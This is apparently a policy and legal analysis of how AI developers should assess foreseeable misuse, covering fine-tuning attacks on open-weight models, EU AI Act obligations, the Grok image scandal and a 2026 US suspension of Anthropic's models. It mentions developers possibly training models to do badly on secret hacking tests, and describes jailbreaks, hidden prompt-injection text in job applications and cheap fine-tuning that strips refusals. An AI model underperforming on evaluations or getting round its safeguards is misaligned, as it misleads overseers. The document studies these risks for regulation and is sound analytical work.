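| TAR and similar defences (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*) | Open-weight models | More than 90% of harmful requests with no further attack | Simple attacks without fine-tuning |
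| Filtering of biology texts (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt |
| Filtering of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Up to 3 billion parameters | Very little fine-tuning | At most about $80 of computing |
| Suppression during training (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion parameters | Over 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone | Enough fine-tuning on medical text |

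Filtering also has to be strict to have any effect. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Reporting that data was filtered therefore shows very little until the developer tests the filtered model, preferably after trying to restore the removed knowledge.

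These methods don't suit Model V well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. Finding and exploiting software flaws depends a good deal on general programming skill, which the developer can't filter out of a model that has to read code. The developer could publish a version that finds flaws but was trained without any exploits. However, attackers could easily find material to fine-tune it on in public hacking competitions, which OpenAI used to build much of its own hacking dataset.

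Limited resistance to fine-tuning is more useful on the developer's own service, where the developer caps how much a customer can train a model, than in released weights, where there is no cap. If a safeguard holds for 10,000 training steps and the service allows 1,000 per model, an attacker can't simply keep training until it fails. The developer still has to stop customers from continuing the training in a second job, and test the safeguard against the kinds of data that get past the service's screening.

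### How far ahead the assessor has to look

A test of fine-tuned weights shows what people can do with them at the time of the test. The weights stay the same afterwards, but people find better training methods, collect better data and build better tools around the model. Let T be the test score at which a model becomes dangerous, s the score of the assessor's fine-tuned version, d an allowance for attackers who have better data, and g the yearly gain from new methods and tools. The inability claim then holds for about

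(T − s − d) / g

years. If the danger threshold is 50 per cent, the fine-tuned version scores 30, the allowance for better data is 5 and the yearly gain is 6, the claim lasts two and a half years. For open weights, the claim then expires but the model remains available.

Nobody knows g well, and it may change over time. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking version of gpt-oss, and none added more than four percentage points. This is some evidence that no easy gains remained in August 2025, but it isn't evidence that later methods would add as little.

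The price of computing also matters. By their estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them at least once. Someone searching published code for flaws can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, which an intruder on a live network can hardly do, and as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford that many attempts. An assessor should therefore report how the score rises with the number of attempts, not just the score for a few.

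Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set the capability levels that trigger concern more conservatively for open weights than for closed models. The framework comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a developer that publishes open models, so this recommendation doesn't come only from companies with closed models to protect. They also argue that, for the largest open models, the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such a model takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is a good reason to worry less about amateurs in the first months after a release. It becomes weaker as hardware improves, and Tse and colleagues note that a single maliciously altered copy can reach many users.

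A developer could reasonably argue that an assessment mostly needs to cover the period in which the model is among the best that people can download. By the time new tools make today's weights dangerous, attackers will probably have better models, so the old weights would add little risk. This happened on a small scale when two rivals caught up with gpt-oss during its assessment. The argument fails if other developers stop releasing such models because they have become too dangerous, since the last one released would then remain the best available for a long time.

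### When the model is capable enough to do the harm

The inability argument fails once a fine-tuned version of the model can do the harm. The developer can then rely on safeguards if the model is behind an interface, as in the uplift calculation for Model V, but with open weights it would have to rely on safeguards that researchers have so far removed cheaply wherever they had suitable data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both tamper resistance and testing under realistic tampering as unsolved problems. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then require new methods and a society better able to withstand attacks.

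An assessment can still cover fine-tuning in this situation by reporting what the altered model does, but it can't support the claim that the release is safe in absolute terms. The developer can argue only that attackers already have something nearly as good, that defences outside the model will hold, or that the benefits outweigh the harm. Fine-tuning experiments can support the first argument. The other two depend on evidence about hospitals, laboratories and police forces, which an AI company is poorly placed to collect.

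CDT and Data & Society feared that a duty to cover such misuse would amount to a ban on open weights. For a model like Model V, a strict limit on absolute risk would have that effect, while a limit on marginal risk would allow the release if a comparable model were already available. The developer still needs to test under either limit, because it can't know whether the model exceeds the limit until it has tried to misuse it.

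As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it can't undo a release. The developer of Model V could sell access through the guarded interface for a year, let software companies and hospitals use it to repair their systems, and then repeat the fine-tuning test against the tools and defences available by then. Waiting holds back researchers and small firms that need the weights, so it is hard to justify for a weak model, but it makes much more sense for a model that has just failed the test.

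## What European Union law requires

In the European Union, a developer's duty to assess misuse depends on what it puts on the market. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, for the most capable general-purpose models and, since 2 December 2026, for systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

| Rules | How misuse comes in | When they apply | Highest fine |
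|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems (Article 9) | The provider evaluates the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The provider assesses and reduces large-scale risks from the model's use, which includes misuse | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
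| Systems that make the banned images (Article 5) | Release is illegal if foreseeable misuse produces the images and the safeguards are inadequate | Since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### Hiring software and other high-risk systems

High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as machinery. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage a system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must first identify the risks of using the system as intended, then evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must also evaluate any other risks it finds by monitoring the system after release.

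Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and intends recruiters to read the best applications themselves. It can foresee that a busy recruiter will reject the bottom half unread, and that some applicants will hide instructions in white text telling the software to rank them first, which works much like a jailbreak. An assessment that assumed careful recruiters and honest applicants wouldn't satisfy Article 9 of the AI Act. Article 15 separately requires the software to resist outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses.

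The duty to act on foreseeable misuse is weaker than the duty to evaluate it. The step in Article 9 that requires risk management measures refers only to the risks of the intended purpose. Read literally, it lets a provider evaluate a misuse and then do nothing about it. Other articles narrow this gap. The provider's instructions must warn about foreseeable misuse that creates risks, and human oversight must aim to reduce those risks. Recital 65 describes foreseeable misuse with the older phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which makes it harder to argue that the Act's definition is much broader than the one in product standards.

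A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. The EU amended this rule in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and to give it technical access for testing. This is close to what CDT and Data & Society wanted for customers of general-purpose models. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so it can again reduce its obligations by narrowing the purpose it declares.

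Article 9 does not apply yet because the Omnibus deferred the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the Irish law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Once the rules apply, they probably still won't cover Model V, the flaw-finding model, because the Act doesn't treat tools intended solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

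### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Model V would more likely fall under the rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes such a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

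Article 55 refers to neither intended purpose nor foreseeable misuse, but its word "use" is broad enough to include misuse. Recital 110 removes most of the doubt by listing the conditions of misuse, the way a developer releases the model and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. It also draws attention to intentional misuse, weapons and hacking. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. A provider would therefore struggle to defend an assessment that covered only well-intentioned use of an unmodified model.

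The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other adequate way that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk, and Meta refused to sign.

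Under that chapter, the provider has to look beyond the model itself. As far as it can reasonably foresee, it should consider what software others may build the model into and how much computing power they may use to run it. If the developer of Model V expects customers to put the model into an agent that runs programs and retries for hours, the developer can't rely on single-question tests. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that safety depends on the surrounding system. The code also treats safety as dependent on that system, but calls on the developer to predict what the system will be.

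Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what the misusers in each scenario could realistically do. That means well-funded fine-tuning for an attack by a state, and much less for a novice with a chat window. But when a model's weights are open, novices can use copies that others have altered, so testing only a novice's own attempts at fine-tuning would underestimate the risk.

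The code requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. The more a developer's argument for release relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer should test it. The developer of Model V can't use an inability argument, so it would have to test its classifier thoroughly. Testers should consider whether safeguards work as planned, whether people have already got around them, and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

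The developer also decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept. It has to leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after testing, the tests missed some abilities, or people circumvent the safeguards. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify the release and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The publication of a universal jailbreak would presumably be one such condition.

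A Model Report is therefore quite close to a safety case, and its scope clearly includes foreseeable misuse. Its main weakness is that the company still proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. METR complained that OpenAI had not published such thresholds for gpt-oss. Under the code, the AI Office should at least see these thresholds, but the public may get only a summary.

The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The code calls for safeguards that suit the way a developer releases its model, and lists staged access as one option, for example keeping the weights private at first. A developer that publishes the weights can hardly claim that the model's refusals are robust to fine-tuning, so it would need another argument for the release.

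A provider doesn't have to meet the code's security commitment, which is mostly about theft, if anyone can already download a more capable model. This makes sense because a thief would gain little. The exemption does not excuse the provider from assessing what the model can do.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Article 55 applies to providers, so a person who fine-tunes someone else's model has these duties only if she becomes the provider of the new version. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as the indicator, and a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original model. If the modifier can't know or estimate that number and the original model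 has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

Suppose Model V has 100 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit is 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. To convert money into operations, assume a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Modification of Model V | Operations | Share of the limit | Does the modifier become a provider? |
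|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, as in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.002% | No |
| Spending $1 million on computing, the minimum budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker | 7 × 10^23 | 7% | No |
| Retraining on 20 trillion tokens, for about $17 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 120% | Yes |

Someone who trains Model V to stop refusing requests would use far less than the limit of a third of the original computing power. That limit is a reasonable sign that someone has built what amounts to a new model, but a poor sign of danger, because modifications that take very little computing power can remove the safeguards. METR's hypothetical biology start-up would also fall outside Article 55 unless it retrained the model on an enormous scale.

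The Commission could still argue that a modification that uses little computing power significantly changes a model's systemic risk, since the computing threshold is only an indicator. Unless it does, Article 55 requires only the original developer to assess the altered copies, and the developer must do so before release, as part of assessing the foreseeable uses of its own model. This follows from the Act's structure, though neither the Act nor the guidelines state it so plainly.

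### The Grok images

The newest rules are a response to a scandal that a ban on purpose-built tools might not have prevented. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). X announced restrictions in January.

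Later that month, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The case is partly about whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the network. The DSA requires very large platforms to do this kind of release assessment for changes that could greatly affect their risks. Opening proceedings isn't a finding of guilt, and the Commission reported no outcome when it announced on 2 December that the new ban applied.

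In November 2025, before the scandal, the European Parliament called for action against "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. It added a ban to its position on the Digital Omnibus in March 2026, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May. The final regulation bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

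The ban on intimate images does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the Grok images showed people in swimwear or underwear, so only some of the three million would be illegal under this rule. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, mentions generated pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. These pictures helped bring the subject back into the news, but the ban would probably not cover them either.

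### Foreseeable and reproducible

Article 5(1a) sets out two cases in which a provider may not put such a system on the market. In the first, making the banned material is the system's intended purpose. The second applies to general image generators and chatbots, and has two conditions:

- The system's design, training, abilities or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and getting it doesn't require "significant technical modification".
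- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The ban applies only if both conditions hold. As William Fry puts it, capability alone does not trigger it. A provider can therefore defend its release, as in a safety case, by showing either that the system can't readily produce the material or that its safeguards are good enough.

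Sadia Berdaï, who works on AI at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that this was "not a strict prohibition" and that it concerned a system's intended purpose and how people use it. Her description fits the first case and the rule for users, but it fits the second case less well, because there a company can break the law with a system it meant for something else.

After the Grok scandal, hardly any company with a capable image generator could call this misuse unforeseeable. 444.hu cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on 181 nudification sites, which received on average more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The evidence for foreseeability is that there have been many past incidents, many people are motivated to misuse these tools, and doing so takes almost no skill.

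"Reproducible" is therefore the more important limit, and the regulation doesn't define it. The word presumably excludes a result that nobody can get again, but it is less clear how often a request has to work. If a prompt produces a banned image in one attempt out of 20, a user who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. A sensible assessment would report the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts, since trying again takes the user only a few seconds.

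The easiest case is a tool that usually complies with a plain request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's tests, in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt, without jailbreaking or retraining. If such a tool has no safeguards, both conditions seem to be met.

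The same rule covers jailbreaks. Under recital 12, safeguards should deal with reasonably foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and writing a prompt doesn't modify the system. So a provider has to consider jailbreaks, at least those that people already share and those that a competent tester would soon find, but it does not have to stop every one.

### Reasonable and adequate safeguards

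Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Safeguards should be reasonable for the particular system. They must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material to be adequate.

The recital's "sufficiently reduce" is weaker than the article's "reliably prevent". It is also more realistic, because no developer can yet stop every jailbreak, but neither text sets an acceptable failure rate. The limit could be a rate per request, a cost per successful jailbreak or an expected number of victims, and these measures can lead to different conclusions. A filter that misses one banned request in 10,000 would still miss 100 a day if users made a million such requests daily.

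The recital also makes it harder for a provider to justify its safeguards by pointing to those of competitors. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver 2026), an article on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people but that users can get around the blocks. A provider that only copied these companies' filters might match the state of the art, but it would still have to show that the filters reduce the likelihood enough. This requirement is closer to the stricter of Teichmann's two positions on risks that nobody has solved.

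The word "demonstrably" matters most for release assessments. Article 5 does not require a provider to write one, but a provider that has never tried to misuse its own image generator will find it hard to demonstrate that misuse rarely succeeds. William Fry thinks a provider that relied on contract terms alone would also struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. A company therefore can't satisfy this rule simply by forbidding the misuse and leaving it out of the assessment.

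Testing is difficult when the output may be illegal. Recital 13 allows for red teams that check whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material, where national law gives them a defence. A developer with testers in several countries would therefore have to check each country's law. For intimate images of adults, testers can use photographs of people who have consented.

The duty to correct misuse continues after release. A company that runs its system through a website can track reports of misuse and fix its filters for all users. If it learns of a working jailbreak and does nothing, good pre-release results probably won't protect it. This continuing duty is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the ban, because the AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available for the first time. But Köver reports that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems,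 which suggests that the ban also covers systems already on sale.

The ban on use also covers a deployer who deliberately makes the material, including by getting around the safeguards. The provider remains responsible for its safeguards, so the developer and the misuser can both be at fault under EU law.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph may therefore be committing a crime under national law without breaching the Act. This casts doubt on the conclusion in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish digital rights blog, that private individuals are now breaking the Act as well. Since many misusers are probably private individuals, the Act deals with them mainly through its requirements for providers.

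### Fine-tuning and open weights

The regulation's treatment of fine-tuning is less clear than its treatment of jailbreaking, because it does not define "significant technical modification". The phrase could refer to how much work a modification takes, how much it changes the system, or how difficult it is for the person generating the images. These can differ greatly for image generators, which are commonly fine-tuned by training a small add-on file, known as a LoRA, that changes the images an existing model produces. Making a LoRA takes some skill and a set of pictures, but using one that somebody else has made may take only a single download.

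| How a user gets the banned image | Is this a significant technical modification? |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No |
| Jailbreak copied from a forum | No |
| Switching off a filter with one line in a settings file | Probably not |
| Downloading someone else's add-on | Unclear: little work for the user, but a large change in behaviour |
| Collecting pictures and training a new add-on | Probably, though it is getting easier |
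| Retraining the whole model | Yes |

The computing threshold for general-purpose models would be a bad guide here. Almost any add-on takes far less than a third of the computing power used in the original training, so applying the threshold would make nearly every modification insignificant and leave the original provider responsible for nearly everything strangers do to the model. A better test might be whether an ordinary user could make the change with tools that were already easy to find. That would fit the ban's aim of stopping people from producing such images in large numbers.

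Whether the ban reaches people who only publish weights is also uncertain. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as an interface. Alexandersson points out that the Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned systems, but that sharing weights alone isn't obviously covered. However, recital 12 mentions open-source releases when it discusses how a provider should correct misuse, so lawmakers evidently expected some open releases to count as systems, perhaps those that include a working image generator.

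Under the recital, open developers are expected to do less after release, when they can no longer fix the copies people have downloaded. Corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the developer distributes the system.

This relief doesn't extend to the initial safeguards the developer needs. Most of the measures in the recital stop working once a user runs or retrains the model independently, so the developer is left mainly with cleaning the training data. If a model was trained without intimate pictures, a user may have to train it further before it can generate them realistically, and the developer can then argue that the outcome requires significant technical modification. This argument is weaker if a ready-made add-on for an earlier version of the model is already circulating.

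On Köver's reading of the new rules, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system. This resembles the proposal by Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, and Alexandersson also thinks the ban can reach people who adapt a general model and offer a finished system for undressing people in images. But Article 5 contains no general rule that modifying a model makes someone liable for it as a new system. The ban clearly covers a person who publishes an undressing system, because making the banned images is its intended purpose. The original developer could also have broken the law if the safeguards were easy to remove without significant technical modification.

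The Commission may settle some of these points in guidelines on how the bans apply. It published a draft on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply with the rule before they had final guidance on its vaguest terms.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the new ban. Under recitals 31 and 32, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, and the Commission supervises systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X seems to meet both descriptions. A national authority, which in Germany is the Federal Network Agency, would usually supervise a small nudification app that uses someone else's open model.

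For AI systems built into very large online platforms, the Commission will start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires. An assessment that leaves out how users will misuse an image generator could therefore expose a platform to enforcement under both the DSA and the AI Act.

In June, Soares reported that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. Germany has made some progress since then, and Köver cites a report that its agency has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. That is a modest number, since the agency must also supervise many other kinds of AI. Köver also doubts that authorities can reach providers in obscure parts of the internet, who have the least reason to cooperate. Large companies with general image generators are easier to find. According to Köver, the ban applies only to the part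 of such a system that produces the banned content, so a company could presumably disable that function and keep the rest of its chatbot running.

The Commission acted first against distributors. On 2 December, it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It wants to know whether people can find nudification apps through these services and what the companies have done to prevent it. The Commission made the requests under the DSA, and they don't test whether any image generator has adequate safeguards under the AI Act. As tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* explains, the answers could lead to an investigation and a fine, but a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

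Anyone can now complain to the authorities about a banned system, and the Commission says people can also enforce the ban directly in court. A court might have to decide what "reproducible" or "adequate" means before a regulator does, since a victim could show a judge the prompt that produced the picture of her.

The Commission has had full powers over general-purpose models with systemic risk since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test a model itself, demand better safeguards and, if necessary, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers suit a model that users reach only through an interface, but an order to withdraw Model V would do little once its weights were public. The AI Office's best chance to find out that the developer ignored fine-tuning is therefore the Model Report it receives when the model goes on the market, but the report may not arrive until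 the day of release.

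## What the United States, the United Kingdom and China have required

In June 2026, two months before the European Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models, the US government forced a leading model off the market because somebody had jailbroken it. No US law specified how well a model had to resist jailbreaks, and the government didn't explain in its letter to the company what was wrong with the model.

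### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

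Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model, according to media reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

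On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. Less capable models found the same software flaws, and a new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

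An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan notes that Politico's source said the government had asked for feedback on the model.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has worked on export controls and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, gives the most useful independent account. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the research paper. The researchers gave three Claude models code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts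 for testing the repairs. Moussouris says defenders do this work every day.

Her account supports Anthropic's, although Anthropic chose to show her the paper. The open letter that other security experts signed is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because most of them had not read the paper. Their best point, reported in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, was that AI had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since 2025, and that other commercial and open models could reproduce what the researchers had shown.

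Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence. She was partly right, since Anthropic blocked the technique but the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Unnamed officials gave Fox Business a much more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that were true, the jailbreak would be universal or close to it. No public evidence supports the claim, and it conflicts with what Moussouris and Anthropic say the research showed. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but couldn't establish the basis for it. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese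 access with the company.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and only demanded that the company take the model down within 90 minutes.

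### Which standard the government applied

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the letter cites. One provision allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both concern who might obtain a technology, and neither sets a standard for how hard a model must be to jailbreak or how much a jailbreak must add to what people can already do.

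Lawyers doubt that the export rules cover access to a hosted model. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, and that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order in June. The rules also exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. That exemption would presumably cover published weights more easily than a model nobody can download, so the legal theory behind the letter applies most easily to the developers who keep the most control over misuse.

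The officials' explanations suggest a different test, based on what a model can do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were no more capable than Mythos, and that any future model beyond that level would have to go through the government before release. Under this test, a jailbreak matters because it shows that the safeguards can fail, even if this one produced nothing new. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the dangerous abilities were close.

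If so, Anthropic's strongest evidence showed only that the known jailbreak added no capability, while the officials were worried about the next one. Their worry is reasonable for a model that, by Anthropic's account, can hack better than all but the most skilled people when it runs without safeguards. But a minor jailbreak is poor evidence that a serious one will follow soon, especially when the model's classifiers are designed to block a lot of harmless work. Testers had spent many hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, which is better evidence about that risk, though it can't rule one out. Anthropic says the US government was among those testers before the launch.

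Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is right if the standard is "no jailbreaks", but less obviously right if it covers only models above the Mythos level, since few models would be above that level at first. The standard would then block more releases as other developers caught up.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked for the standard in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on, whether it had evaluated all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. In effect, they were asking the government for the reverse of a safety case, an argument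 that the model was unsafe.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave partial answers at a hearing on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, done at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other departments don't necessarily review such letters as they do licence applications. CAISI has not published an evaluation that explains the suspension, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts are hard to reconcile unless the government considers even very strong safeguards insufficient for this model.

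The way the suspension ended doesn't show what standard a release must meet either. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases models. Commerce had also updated its risk evaluation, and it kept the right to reimpose the controls. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. Another developer could learn from the letter that cooperation counts for a lot, but not how many hours of failed red-team attempts would make a release safe from suspension.

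### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an order on exactly this kind of model. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme, which works as follows:

1. The government develops a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and sets the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
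2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

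The order measures misuse only by a model's capabilities. It contains no test of safeguards and doesn't mention jailbreaks, fine-tuning or modified copies. The only capability it covers is hacking, so a model wouldn't become a covered model just because it could help someone grow a pathogen. CAISI fills part of this gap through voluntary agreements to test models before release for chemical and biological risks as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

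Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The suspension weakened that assurance, because Commerce used a different law to much the same effect. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the order. Sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. The framework it was supposed to follow wasn't due until August.

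OpenAI seems to have learned from seeing a competitor lose its main product for 18 days. On 26 June, it released its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview as government-mandated, which goes further than OpenAI's own wording, but the difference may matter little to a developer that has just seen a competitor's product withdrawn.

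The administration finished the framework in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on what an assessment must cover. When asked in July whether there would be public rules for the whole industry, Kessler answered, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

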